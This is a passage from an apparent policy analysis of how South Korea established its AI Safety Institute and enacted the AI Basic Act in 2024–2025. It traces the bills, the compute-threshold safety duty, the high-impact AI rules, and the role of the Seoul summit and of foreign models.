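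The hosting explanation passes its hoop test because the first sign of Korean interest in an institute came after the country had agreed to host. Emulation passes the same test because Korean officials learned of the British and American plans at the meeting where their country became the next host. The order of events therefore cannot separate the two influences. Canada announced money for a safety institute in April 2024 even though it was not hosting the next summit, so a Korean government with no summit to prepare might have done the same a few months later.

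Hosting the summit very probably determined when South Korea committed itself, even if the idea had come from London and Washington. Lee had promised in November to study the idea, and the only firm decision on record came on the summit's first day.

### From announcement to opening

In May the government had little to show for the institute beyond a name and a parent organisation. In their September 2024 survey, Yoo and colleagues were still calling for its functions and role to be defined, and they reviewed the British, American and Japanese institutes to see what a Korean one might do. A state think tank may publish such a paper after officials have privately made up their minds, but the government's own account also describes the design work as happening in stages. Officials visited countries including Britain, the United States and Japan, and then an advisory committee and a preparatory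 committee worked out the institute's aims, functions and operating plan.

The science ministry presented the result on 18 October to a committee of ministers and outside members that decides information and communications policy. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*, the institute would be part of ETRI and occupy one floor of a research centre in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It would have divisions for policy, evaluation and technology. It would open with ten ETRI employees and some staff on loan from other organisations, and later add about twenty people. Its research would include ways to deal with deepfakes, a subject the April Initiative had already assigned to the safety technology project.

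That overlap suggests that the summit changed the form of the government's plans for safety research. In April the government was planning the research as another technology programme, with results due by 2027. After the summit it wanted an organisation with a director, an office and foreign counterparts. A research programme would have met the wording of the Seoul Declaration equally well, but there would have been no director to attend meetings of safety institutes.

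The next such meeting may have set the timetable in the autumn. Officials said in October that the institute would open before attending the San Francisco meeting of the international network on 20 and 21 November. On 12 November the ministry appointed Kim Myung-joo, a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University, as director for a three-year term, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Professor Kim Myung-joo of Seoul Women's University Appointed as the First Director* (2024). Kim went to the San Francisco meeting as director, but the institute did not open until about a week later.

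The institute opened on 27 November, just over six months after Yoon's speech. The ministry presented it as a follow-up to the Seoul summit, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). Twenty-four organisations joined a consortium to work with the institute, including the technology companies Naver, Kakao and KT and several leading universities.

Six months is fast for a new public body. ETRI made that easier because it could supply employees and a legal home from the start. The speed also fits a government keeping a public promise better than one carrying out a plan already finished in private, which would not have needed study visits and a preparatory committee. But *The Asia Business Daily* does not give dates for the visits. If officials went abroad before May, some design work had already begun when Yoon spoke.

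The institute and the National AI Committee already existed when the Act passed, but the Ministry of Science and ICT still listed their "establishment" among its contents. In the official text (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025), Article 7 covers the committee and Article 12 covers the institute.

### The bill that died a week after the summit

Legislators had been discussing an AI law since July 2020, more than three years before anyone named South Korea as a summit host. In the April Initiative, the ministries called for early passage of a bill that merged seven others, hoping it would help South Korea lead international discussion of AI rules. They also recorded that a subcommittee had approved the merged bill in February 2023, which supports the Korean software association's account over the report that the whole committee approved it.

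If hosting the summit could have helped pass the AI bill, May 2024 was the most likely time. The government wanted the bill, foreign leaders and ministers were discussing AI safety with their Korean hosts, and the Assembly had a few days left. There was also talk of a late agreement between the parties. The summit closed on 22 May, and the bill expired when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May.

The failure is weak evidence of how legislators felt about AI. That Assembly passed only 2,963 of 25,857 bills, or 11.4%, the lowest share on record, according to The Asia Business Daily's *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate Lowest at 11.4%*. The parties were fighting over whether to appoint special prosecutors in politically charged cases, and much other legislation stalled. A bill to extend tax credits for chip factories expired, although chips are South Korea's most valuable industry. A bill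 against leaks of industrial technology faced little opposition but also expired, because the Judiciary Committee did not meet to consider it.

The episode does show a limit to the hosting explanation, because hosting the summit did not give the opposition a reason to help the president pass a bill in the last week of a hostile Assembly's term.

### A new Assembly and the November agreement

The new Assembly's term began on 30 May, and members had to start again with new AI bills. The science committee held a hearing on them on 24 September. The Asia Business Daily's *Deadlock Between Ruling and Opposition Parties on 'Controversial Bills'* reports that two days later the Assembly passed 83 bills on which the parties agreed, but not the AI bills.

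One of the 83 raised the penalties for distributing fake videos to match those for illegal filming, so legislators who wanted to act against deepfakes could do so directly, and did. The AI bills were pending on the same day but did not advance. Public alarm may have kept AI on the Assembly's agenda through the autumn, but it was not enough to pass a general AI law.

Also on 26 September, Yoon held the first meeting of the National AI Committee. The Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) presented it as a step towards becoming one of the top three countries in AI, with private investment and the use of AI in industry on the agenda. The committee started three months later than the Initiative had promised. Ministers were late with the body meant to direct all AI policy but kept to the timetable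 for a small institute that foreign governments were expecting. Neither timetable was legally binding. This single delay is weak evidence for the hosting explanation.

The parties moved the law forward. Their policy chiefs agreed on 13 November to pass it, and a subcommittee approved the merged text on 21 November. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* reports that the subcommittee also voted that afternoon to abolish an unpopular law on phone subsidies, which both parties wanted to repeal. The AI bill seems to have advanced as part of a year-end batch of bills the parties had agreed on, unconnected to any event abroad. The full science committee approved it on 26 November, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute opened the next day, but nothing in the record links the two dates.

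The previous Assembly took about thirty-one months to get from its first AI bill to a merged text in subcommittee. The new Assembly finished both the subcommittee and committee stages within six months of taking office. The calendar explanation predicts such speed early in a term.

The timing of foreign influence is harder to establish. The newspaper's reporters credit the EU's AI Act with giving the Korean bill its momentum. EU governments gave that act their final approval in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, so any effects of the two on Korean legislators would have begun at about the same time. Either effect would also have been slow, since the Korean bill expired that month and the legislation was still stuck in September.

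### Passage during the impeachment crisis

On the night of 3 December 2024, a week after the committee vote, President Yoon declared martial law. Legislators voted within hours to end it, and on 14 December they impeached him, which suspended his powers until the Constitutional Court could rule. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo became acting president.

The AI bill was delayed only briefly. The Assembly's regular session began on 2 September and could last no more than 100 days, so it had to end by about 10 December. The Judiciary Committee took up the bill a week later, on 17 December. The crisis may have caused the delay, though two weeks would have been a tight schedule in any year.

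The committee's debate shows how much members were willing to leave for later. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes three objections:

- Kim Yong-min, an opposition member, attacked the exemption for defence and national security. He pointed out that someone had tracked legislators' locations during what he called the recent insurrection, and asked whether the exemption would cover AI used in that way.
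- Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected to the science ministry's power to investigate companies, which he said was not in the original bills.
- An official from the culture ministry wanted AI developers to disclose lists of their training data.

The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, answered the first objection by saying that the Assembly could pass separate laws on defence AI, and the last by saying that Han had settled the matter that morning. The committee approved the bill the same day. Kim's question was serious, because soldiers had entered the Assembly building two weeks earlier. It did not delay the bill, which suggests that the agreement between the parties had become firm.

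On 26 December the plenary passed the Act, with 260 of the 264 members taking part voting in favour, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, an article by Andrews for IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. No party holds close to 260 of the Assembly's 300 seats. By the time the bill reached the acting president on 10 January 2025, the Assembly had impeached Han as well, and the finance minister, Choi Sang-mok, had taken over. Choi had fifteen days to sign or veto it. Investigators arrested Yoon on 15 January, and the Act became law on 21 January as Act No. 20676, to take effect a year later.

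Three men held the president's powers between the committee vote and promulgation. Lee Jong-ho, the minister who hosted the second day of the summit, had left office before the autumn. It is therefore hard to see the final vote as a result of the summit meant to benefit its host. Most of those voting belonged to the opposition, which had just impeached the president and had no wish to improve his record.

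That contrast deserves limited weight, however, because the parties made their agreement on 13 November and the committee approved the text on 26 November, when Yoon was still in office and nobody outside his circle expected martial law. The agreement survived his suspension, but the stronger evidence about its origin is that opposition leaders accepted the bill in November, when he stood to share the credit.

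Members of the Judiciary Committee argued about defence, investigations and copyright, and the reported debate does not mention Article 32. Judging by the dates, the parties decided to legislate in the autumn, well after the summit. The frontier duty could have entered the text at any point between the introduction of the new bills and committee approval in November, a period that began just after the summit.

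## How the safety clauses entered the bills

The AI Basic Act came mainly from a bill that Chung Jeom-sig of the governing People Power Party introduced on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the Seoul summit closed. His bill provided for a safety institute and imposed a safety duty on some systems based on the amount of computing used to train them. The merged bill of February 2023 had neither clause.

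On 31 October 2024 four civil-society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, submitted *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), an opinion that contains a useful comparison of the eleven AI bills then before the Assembly. The groups wanted stricter rules than nearly all the bills contained, so their judgements are partisan. Their tables are easier to trust because they cite bill and article numbers, and because the law firm Lee & Ko described the main clauses in the same way in *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI*, which covers the same eleven bills as they stood on 28 October.

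### Eleven bills in October 2024

The Assembly numbers bills in the order it receives them, so a bill's number gives a rough date when the exact day is missing. The June dates come from Shin & Kim's *세종Law Focus* (2024), a weekly digest of new bills.

| Sponsor | Side | Introduced | Bill number in the term | Safety institute | Rules for the most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Governing | Probably the first days of the term | 53 | Yes | None |
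| Chung Jeom-sig | Governing | 17 June | 543 | Yes | Safety duty above a compute threshold |
| Cho In-chul | Opposition | 19 June | 673 | No | None |
| Kim Sung-won | Governing | 19 June | 675 | No | None |
| Six others | One governing, five opposition | After 19 June | 1158 to 3960 | No | None |
| Kim Woo-young | Opposition | Last of the eleven, by 28 October | 4250 | No | Reporting duties for high-risk foundation models |

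Only Ahn and Chung provided for a safety institute in their bills, and on this point they were following the government. Both belonged to the governing party and introduced their bills after President Yoon had announced the institute on 21 May, Ahn probably within two weeks. Ahn, who founded the antivirus company AhnLab, would have taken an interest in AI without a summit, but Lee & Ko connect the clause with the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul texts, and the dates are consistent with that. None of the seven opposition bills included an institute, although the campaigners, who disliked much else in the bills, welcomed the idea.

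The frontier duty did not spread in the same way. Ahn's bill included the institute but not the duty, so people drafting AI bills after the summit did not necessarily adopt both clauses. Chung's duty applied to companies offering generative AI whose cumulative training compute passed a threshold to be set by enforcement decree. These companies had to identify, assess and mitigate risks over the AI system's whole life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Article 32 of the Act requires the same two tasks.

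Kim Woo-young of the opposition Democratic Party was the only sponsor to define a general-purpose foundation model, meaning a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. His bill would have required companies responsible for high-risk models of this kind to report on their training data, safety evaluation results and cybersecurity measures. It was also one of two bills that kept the old principle of "allow first, regulate later". Evidently, a legislator could want hardly any rules for ordinary AI and still want the government to monitor the strongest models. And since the idea had a sponsor on each side of the Assembly, the opposition did not have to accept it as a concession to the president.

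Only one of the eleven bills contained the compute-based duty, while six required companies to tell users about generative AI and label its output. Public alarm about fake images can explain why labels were so popular.

### The governing party's text

Chung chaired the People Power Party's policy committee. His bill had 108 sponsors, far more than the required ten and the same as the number of seats the party had won in April. Shin & Kim's digest for that week lists three other bills with 108 sponsors each, on digital inclusion, the content industry and workplace accidents. The AI bill was plainly part of a party programme introduced under the names of individual members.

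No document so far shows whether the science ministry wrote the text for the party. Korean ministries sometimes pass drafts to friendly legislators, because a member's bill avoids much of the consultation required for a government bill. Chung's bill would have suited the ministry well. Under it, the science minister would draw up the national AI plan every three years, decide in doubtful cases whether a product was high-risk, and run the institute that President Yoon had announced in May. But a party that had only consulted the ministry might have written the same thing.

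The known dates are consistent with the hosting explanation. The earliest dated text of the frontier duty is Chung's bill, which came four weeks after the summit. That was enough time to write it, because Chung's drafters only had to add a few articles to an existing text. Lee & Ko found that the new Assembly's bills differed little in basic structure from those of the old one.

But those articles may be older than the bill. According to the civil-society groups, the previous Assembly dropped "allow first, regulate later" from its bill after they objected. The clause was in the February 2023 version, so someone kept revising the text after the subcommittee merged it. A safety duty for models trained with large amounts of compute could have entered the same working draft in late 2023 or early 2024, when the EU and the United States had just adopted or agreed on compute thresholds. If a draft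 from that period turned up with the duty in it, the discussions in Seoul could not have produced the duty. The hosting explanation would then depend on the preparations for the summit, and a draft from before November 2023 would rule those out too.

The bill's statement of reasons gives some support to the explanation that South Korea followed foreign examples. In the version Shin & Kim reproduce, the sponsors pointed out that the United States, Britain and the EU were investing heavily in AI while drawing up safety rules suited to their own economies and societies. They wanted a Korean framework that would reduce the risks without holding back the industry. They did not mention the Seoul summit, which is weak evidence against the summit as the source of the bill. A governing party had good reason to advertise an event its own president had just hosted, but sponsors usually justify a law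 by the problem it addresses.

### From Chung's bill to the Act

The Act's title and article numbering show how much of it came from Chung's bill. Its Korean title is the title of his bill with the word for "basic" added, and none of the other ten October bills has that title. In both texts, Article 6 covers the national plan, Articles 7 and 8 the presidential committee, Article 12 the safety institute, Articles 13 and 14 technology and standards, and Article 15 training data. The bills that Cho In-chul and Kim Sung-won introduced two days later put the national plan in Article 5 and the other subjects under different article numbers from Chung's.

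The science committee eventually merged nineteen bills. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a client note on the finished Act, counts five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two with sponsors from both sides. The opposition supplied most of the bills, but the committee seems to have written its changes into the governing party's text.

| Subject | Merged bill, February 2023 | Chung's bill, June 2024 | AI Basic Act, December 2024 |
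|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institute | None | Article 12 | Article 12 |
| Duty based on training compute | None | Generative AI only (Article 30) | Any AI system above the threshold (Article 32) |
| Name for sensitive uses | High-risk domain | AI in high-risk areas | High-impact AI |
| "Allow first, regulate later" | Yes | No | No |
| Assessment of effects on basic rights | None | None | Companies must make an effort (Article 35) |
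| Enforcement against companies | No penalties | No penalties for breaching high-risk duties | Investigations, correction orders and fines |

For frontier AI, the main change is in the second row. The civil-society groups had complained in October that "generative AI" was too narrow a category, because the same general-purpose models would also make predictions and decisions. They asked the Assembly to follow the EU and the United States, which regulated the model regardless of its use. The committee did not adopt their term, but it removed the word "generative" from the duty, which now covers any AI system above the threshold. This changed little at first, since the systems with the largest training runs were generative anyway, but a company can't escape the duty by arguing that its model plans or decides rather than producing text or pictures.

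Article 32 also requires operators to submit the results of their safety work to the science minister. Neither law firm mentions this in its summary of Chung's bill. The requirement may have been in the bill's full text, or the committee may have taken it from the reporting duties Kim Woo-young proposed.

Several other changes went the way the groups wanted:

- Chung had a single category of AI business. The Act separates companies that develop AI from companies that use it to offer a product or service, as Ahn, Kwon Chil-seung and Hwang Hee had done in their bills.
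- Lee Hoon-gi's bill asked companies to try to assess the effects of their AI. Article 35 contains a similar duty of effort.
- The groups said that duties without penalties would not be taken seriously. The merged text gained a power for the ministry to investigate companies, the clause that The Asia Business Daily reported members of the Judiciary Committee attacking in December as a late addition.

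The campaigners may not deserve credit for all of this. They reviewed only eleven of the nineteen bills, and any of the other eight could have supplied the new clauses. They also failed to win the things they cared about most: bans on some kinds of AI, a regulator independent of the science ministry, and rights for people whom an AI system judges without their ever using it. Hwang Hee's bill would have let users of high-risk AI demand an explanation, object to a decision or refuse it, but the committee did not take up that list of rights.

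These changes are some evidence against the version of the champions explanation in which large companies tolerated the law because it was weak. If companies had controlled the merger, the duties would probably have shrunk in committee. Instead, the frontier duty grew, and enforcement was added where there had been almost none. But neither change was expensive for Korean companies at the time. The Act left the threshold to a later decree, so nobody could yet say whether the frontier duty would apply to any Korean model.

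### How "high-risk" became "high-impact"

At the end of October, all eleven bills still used the term "high-risk". Nine referred to "AI in high-risk areas", while Kwon's and Hwang's referred to "high-risk AI". By the time the Assembly voted, the term had changed to "high-impact AI".

The test behind the name changed as well. In most of the bills, according to Lee & Ko, the category meant AI used in areas that may significantly affect life, physical safety and basic rights. That definition depended on the area of use, so almost any AI running in a hospital might have qualified. Under Article 2(4) of the Act, a system is high-impact if it may itself seriously affect or endanger life, safety or basic rights and is used in one of the listed areas. The civil-society groups had argued for this kind of distinction because AI in a high-risk area is not always high-risk. They wanted a more accurate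 definition, but the new test also excludes more systems.

In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a column on how companies should apply the article, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo compares two programs used in hiring. One corrects spelling in job applications and the other ranks the applicants, but only the second in effect decides who gets rejected. Under the ministry's guidelines, a company first checks whether its use falls in a listed area, then looks at how severe and frequent the harm could be and how much a person really controls the outcome. Lee warns that having a manager sign the ranking will not take the system out of the category if the manager simply copied what the system produced.

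The list of areas hardly changed. Chung's bill covered much the same areas as the 2023 bill, from drinking water to police biometrics. The Act added the assessment of pupils from nursery to secondary school. The groups had identified education as a gap when they compared the Korean list with the EU Act and the American order. The Act left out other gaps they had identified, including emotion recognition, elections and the courts.

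It is less clear why the committee chose the word "impact". The drafters may have taken it from Canada's AI bill, which had been before parliament since 2022 and dealt with "high-impact systems". They may also have taken it from the EU Act, although that Act uses "high-impact capabilities" for the strongest general-purpose models, which the Korean Act covers in a different article. It is just as possible that they wanted a milder word than "risk" for products the government hoped to promote. All three explanations would produce the same wording, so the wording is poor evidence for any of them.

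### What the Act requires

Article 33 is one of three articles on companies whose AI may be high-impact. It requires them to check whether a product is high-impact before they offer it, and allows them to ask the science minister to confirm the result. The compulsory check looks like a compromise, since some of the October bills made official confirmation compulsory and others made both steps optional.

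Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to have a plan for managing risks, a plan for protecting users, human supervision of the system, and documents showing the steps they have taken. They must also be able to explain the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the training data in outline. As in Chung's bill, this last duty applies only as far as is technically possible. The groups had asked who would answer for an important decision that nobody could explain. Article 35 adds that companies using high-impact AI must try to assess its effects on people's basic rights beforehand. The assessment is not strictly required, but public bodies must give preference to products that have had one.

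The groups had also predicted that it would be hard to classify some organizations. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, might count as a business using AI or only as a customer of such a business. The Act's distinction between developers and users of AI was meant to help. However, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won complained in November 2026 that it was still unclear which duties fell on whom.

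Article 32 is separate from these rules and does not depend on what the system is used for. A hospital chatbot built on a model above the compute threshold could fall under both sets of rules, while the same model used to help people write computer games would fall under Article 32 alone.

Under Article 12, the minister "may" operate the institute but is not required to. Its tasks include analysing risks, studying ways to evaluate AI, working on standards, cooperating with foreign bodies and helping operators comply with Article 32. It has no power to enter a company or demand a model for testing. Article 40 gives the power to investigate to the minister, and it covers suspected breaches of the frontier duty, the labelling rules and the high-impact rules.

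Most of the Act deals with matters other than safety. Of the 43 articles in the official English text, the fourteen in Chapter III (Articles 13 to 26) promote the industry. They cover research, data, support for small companies and start-ups, specialist training, sales abroad, regional clusters, data centres and an industry association. Articles 31 to 36 put duties on companies. Four others in the same chapter, on ethics principles, voluntary ethics committees, trust policy and certification, mostly set out what the government should encourage. Counting articles is a crude measure, because one short duty can cost a company more than it gains from ten promises of support. But the proportions are consistent with the view of the labour-law scholar Yang Seung-yeop (2025), who writes in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that the Act combines a European concern for basic rights with an American concern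 for industry and leans towards industry.

The civil-society groups thought the promotional chapters unnecessary. An existing law on the "intelligent information society" already allowed the state to support new technologies, they argued, and the science ministry had budgeted about 900 billion won for AI and digital innovation in 2025 without waiting for an AI law. If they were right about the existing law, the Act's main change was the duties it placed on companies. The government presented the Act differently. The Ministry of Science and ICT's announcement opens with a summary that groups the contents under three headings: the committee and the institute, support for the industry, and a basis for trust in high-impact and generative AI. The summary does not list the frontier duty separately. This counts slightly against any account in which South Korea adopted the duty to impress a foreign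 audience, because the ministry would then have wanted people to notice it.

### European and American models

The United States and the EU had set compute thresholds before Chung introduced his bill. President Biden signed an executive order containing one at the end of October 2023, and EU legislators agreed on theirs that December.

| | EU AI Act | US executive order, October 2023 | Korean AI Basic Act |
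|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Left to the enforcement decree, later 10²⁶ |
| Applies to | General-purpose models | Powerful foundation models | AI systems |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect it against theft and attack | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, submit results to the minister |
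| Later history | In force from 1 August 2024, with duties phased in | Revoked on 20 January 2025 | Promulgated on 21 January 2025 |

The general design of Article 32 is closer to the EU Act's than to the American order's. Both laws oblige the company to reduce the risks, while the American order mainly obliged it to tell the government what it was doing. The wording of the trigger also seems to have come from the EU Act, which refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training. The Korean phrase in Chung's bill and in Article 32 means the same thing and uses the same adjective, while the American order refers only to a quantity of computing power. The shared adjective is limited evidence, because anyone writing such a rule would have to say somehow that the figure is a total. The number in the decree, a year later, matches the one in the American order.

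The Korean duty is less demanding than the European one. Article 32 does not mention adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and it does not require companies to protect the model against theft. The European Commission can also place a model below the 10²⁵ threshold in the strict category if it is capable enough, and a developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it doesn't belong there. The Korean minister can apply only the threshold and any conditions the decree attaches to it.

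Kim Woo-young's bill combined American and EU rules in a different way. It required reports on safety tests and cybersecurity, as the American order did, and information about training data, as the EU did. It also divided companies into "providers" and "operators", much as the EU divides them into providers and deployers. The civil-society groups thought its definitions were the clearest in the eleven bills.

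The strongest evidence of copying is in a clause that failed. Kwon Chil-seung's bill was the only one to ban some kinds of AI. It left the enforcement decree to specify which kinds, but it listed exceptions, including searching for crime victims and missing children and preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks. These exceptions closely follow the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, where they applied only to live facial recognition by the police in public places. The EU's final text has "missing persons" where the draft had "missing children", so Kwon's drafters seem to have worked from the older version, directly or through an earlier Korean bill. They also seem to have applied the exceptions to every kind of banned AI, which someone drafting from scratch would be unlikely to do. This is close to conclusive evidence of emulation in Kwon's bill,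 but it only explains the text of one opposition member.

The rules for sensitive uses were borrowed earlier and more loosely. The idea of sorting AI by risk came from Europe and was already in the 2023 bill, and Korean drafters adapted it to their own legal system. Chung's list defines energy by the Energy Act, drinking water by the Drinking Water Management Act and medical devices by the Medical Devices Act. The Assembly left out the EU's four levels of risk, its bans and its compulsory assessment before sale. Yang also notes that the Korean Act has no provisions on welfare benefits, which both the EU Act and the American order covered.

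One borrowed provision, the definition of an "AI system", came from the OECD rather than from the EU or the United States. Most of the October bills defined AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities. The groups objected that this would cover a good deal of old software, including translation programs that predate neural networks, and recommended the OECD's definition, which the EU and the United States were using. The Act keeps the Korean definition of AI but adds one for an "AI system", which infers predictions, recommendations or decisions with varying degrees of autonomy. This addition closely follows the OECD's wording, which South Korea had helped to shape as chair of the expert group behind the OECD's AI principles.

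The summit texts are another possible source for Article 32. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed in Seoul, companies promise to "identify, assess and manage risks" from frontier models and to assess those risks across the AI lifecycle. The leaders' annex mentions monitoring safety incidents. Both tasks in Article 32 therefore appear in documents that South Korea had helped to prepare a month before Chung's bill. But the G7 countries had used almost the same verbs in their October 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, and the EU Act also includes incident reporting. By 2024 this language was standard among officials. The compute threshold is more distinctive, and it is missing from the summit texts. Hosting the summit may have made the duties in Article 32 seem normal or hurried them into a bill, but the threshold, which determines who must comply, came from the EU or the United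 States.

### Why the borrowing does not point to coercion

Similar wording alone cannot distinguish emulation from coercion, because a government acting under a threat would also copy foreign texts, probably more faithfully. The case against coercion depends on what the Koreans changed and on who might have made a demand.

The Korean legislators took the parts they liked from several places. They used a European trigger without the European tests, a European list of sensitive uses without the bans, and an OECD definition next to a Korean one, and they put off setting the most important number. A government giving in to foreign pressure has to deliver what the other side asked for, and it is hard to think of a foreign government that would have demanded this combination.

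It is also unclear why the EU or the United States, the likely sources of outside pressure, would have demanded anything. The EU Act binds Korean companies that sell AI in Europe whether or not South Korea has its own law, so the EU had little to gain by insisting on one. Biden's order required reports to the American government and contained no demands on foreign legislatures. American companies and trade officials did press Seoul over AI rules, but they wanted lighter ones.

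Article 36 suggests that this pressure was limited in 2024. It obliges foreign AI companies above a certain size to appoint an agent in South Korea, who submits their Article 32 results to the minister and helps them meet the high-impact rules. This was an extra obligation for American developers, whose models were the most likely to cross the threshold. The EU has a similar requirement for companies outside its borders, so South Korea may have copied this requirement too.

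## Reasons given by officials, companies and campaigners

Korean officials explained their AI policy many times in 2024, and their explanations varied with the audience. They spoke to foreign leaders about democracy and global norms, and assured Korean companies that the new law would contain very little regulation. Such statements are weak evidence of motive, because a government will praise a summit it hosts whatever its motives, and a ministry courting an industry will tell it what it wants to hear. Statements that came early, gave specifics or risked annoying the audience are more useful.

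### President Yoon's digital diplomacy

Yoon Suk Yeol had been calling for international rules on digital technology since September 2022, more than a year before Britain named South Korea as the next summit host. He first urged a "new digital order" at New York University. In a second New York speech a year later, published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said he had returned to the theme in Davos, at Harvard and at the Sorbonne. In Paris he proposed an international organisation to set digital norms, according to Asia Economy's *Yoon Declares Paris Initiative*. He called the second New York speech "more important than my speech at the U.N. General Assembly", The Washington Times (2023) reported.

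This campaign helps to explain why South Korea wanted to host a summit. Yoon had spent a year promoting a Korean charter, the Digital Bill of Rights, and an international meeting on AI rules gave him somewhere to present it, as he did by video at Bletchley. Afterwards the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that South Korea was becoming "a global leader in normative discussions on AI". The dates therefore support the version of the ambition explanation in which the government mainly wanted recognition. Asia Economy's *Yoon Announces Five Principles of Digital Rights Charter* reports that the strategy also aimed to create a favourable environment for Korean businesses.

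The charter explains much less about the 2024 measures, because a government could promote it without testing any AI models. Its 28 articles cover digital life in general, and the Ministry of Science and ICT stressed in its official guide the need to balance rights and safety with innovation and growth.

When Yoon opened the leaders' session on 21 May 2024, he reminded them of these speeches. He named two dangers, a deepening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. He wanted safety measures to protect society and "preserve democracy", and said the Korean institute would be a "node" in a global network. He did not mention biological weapons or AI that escapes human control, although the ministers included both in their statement the next day. His argument would suit an institute that works on deepfakes and attends international meetings, but he gave no reason for a duty covering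 the models trained with the most computing power.

### The science ministry on the institute and the law

At Bletchley in November 2023, science minister Lee Jong-ho wanted AI to be safe "within the scope that does not hinder the development of AI technology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea calls for AI reliability at global summit* (2023). He sounded more worried in Seoul on 22 May, when he announced the institute's location and told reporters that "we cannot ignore our anxiety over associated risks to our society", as Daum reported. He wanted the institute to cooperate with foreign institutes, work on international standards and find ways to identify AI-made content, such as watermarks. Welcoming the ministers the same day, he attributed the growing concern about AI to "the international community", according to Asia Economy's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and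 ICT*.

Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, the country's second-highest official, gave business leaders a different reason. In remarks for the AI Global Forum that accompanied the summit, he called safety "a crucial factor determining sustainability in the global market", according to Asia Economy's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. This fits the credentials version of the champions explanation. But he wanted the companies he was addressing to sign a safety pledge, so he had reason to tell them that safety would help their business.

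The most informative official statement came two months later, when the vice minister, Kang Do-hyun, gave different reasons for the institute and the law. In Choonsik Yoo's interview *South Korea's vice ICT minister talks AI with MLex* (2024), for a news service that covers regulation, Kang said the government aimed to open the institute by the end of the year, in line with the leaders' agreement at the Seoul summit on a network of such bodies. His reasons for the law were domestic. "This artificial intelligence law is not a law for regulation", he said, describing it as a way to promote innovation with a minimum of rules. He wanted the Assembly to pass it soon because the government needed a statute whenever it had a policy to carry out.

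Kang's account matches the two timetables, in which the institute followed the summit and the law followed the Assembly. The reporter paraphrased what Kang said about the leaders' agreement, and the agreement did not oblige South Korea to open anything. Still, treating a loose promise as a commitment with a deadline is largely what the hosting explanation predicts an official would do. Kang also thought it meaningless to ask whether South Korea would follow the American or the European model, since its system should fit its own circumstances. His denial is only weak evidence against the emulation explanation, because a government that was copying foreign rules would be unlikely to say so.

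The ministry had linked the law to industry before the summit too. On 16 April, a panel of twenty legal and industry experts met under its new AI strategy council. Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations* reports that some participants wanted the pending bill passed before the session ended, to end uncertainty about investment. They also argued that South Korea, unlike the EU, had its own AI industry and needed different rules. Kang hoped the panel would help make the country an "AI G3" power, one of the top three.

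Lee's successor, Yoo Sang-im, continued in the same way. While still a nominee in July, he defended light regulation and the science ministry's leading role, according to Choonsik Yoo's *South Korean science-minister nominee supports soft approach in AI policy* (2024). His remarks in December all served to get the bill through and reassure those who would have to obey it:

- On 11 December, a week after martial law, he told reporters that the Assembly should pass it quickly "for the country", according to Asia Economy's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024).
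- On 19 December he promised an audience at an industry awards ceremony more computing power, tax cuts and large investment funds. Asia Economy's *Minister Yusangim* (2024) reports that he also mentioned research cooperation through the new institute.
- On 23 December he promised to write the enforcement decree so as to minimise regulation. He would not investigate companies over every complaint, he said, because many complaints were malicious. He hoped that the Act would become a global standard and make South Korea "G1", or first in the world, in AI law, according to Asia Economy's *Minister Yusangim of MSIT*.

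Yoo did not describe a danger from AI in any of these reported remarks. When the Act passed on 26 December, he told the press that it would remove uncertainty for companies and encourage large-scale investment. The Ministry of Science and ICT mentioned preventing risks in the same release, but it introduced the law by saying that leading countries were preparing rules favourable to themselves, citing the American order and the EU Act. On this view, countries were using AI laws to compete economically, and South Korea needed a law of its own. This reasoning combines emulation with ambition, and the two can't be neatly separated.

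### What legislators wanted from the law

The science committee heard from experts about the AI bills on 24 September. According to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024), the governing party put industrial promotion first, while the opposition Democratic Party gave more weight to safety rules. Choi Min-hee, the opposition member who chaired the committee, wanted to merge the bills into one. Many participants recommended a law with only the essential provisions, leaving the details for separate rules.

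Interviews with two opposition legislators suggest that the parties were closer than this. Kwon Chil-seung, a former minister for small businesses, had sponsored the only bill to ban some kinds of AI. But Asia Economy's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* reports him saying in August that the law's basic aim was to promote the industry and secure stable private investment. He thought having no rules was a greater risk to companies than having imperfect ones. He compared AI to a kitchen knife, saying that the law should punish people who stab others, but that stabbings were no reason to control the technology for making knives. This reasoning implies that a law should regulate the use of AI and not the training of models, which is roughly the opposite of the frontier duty.

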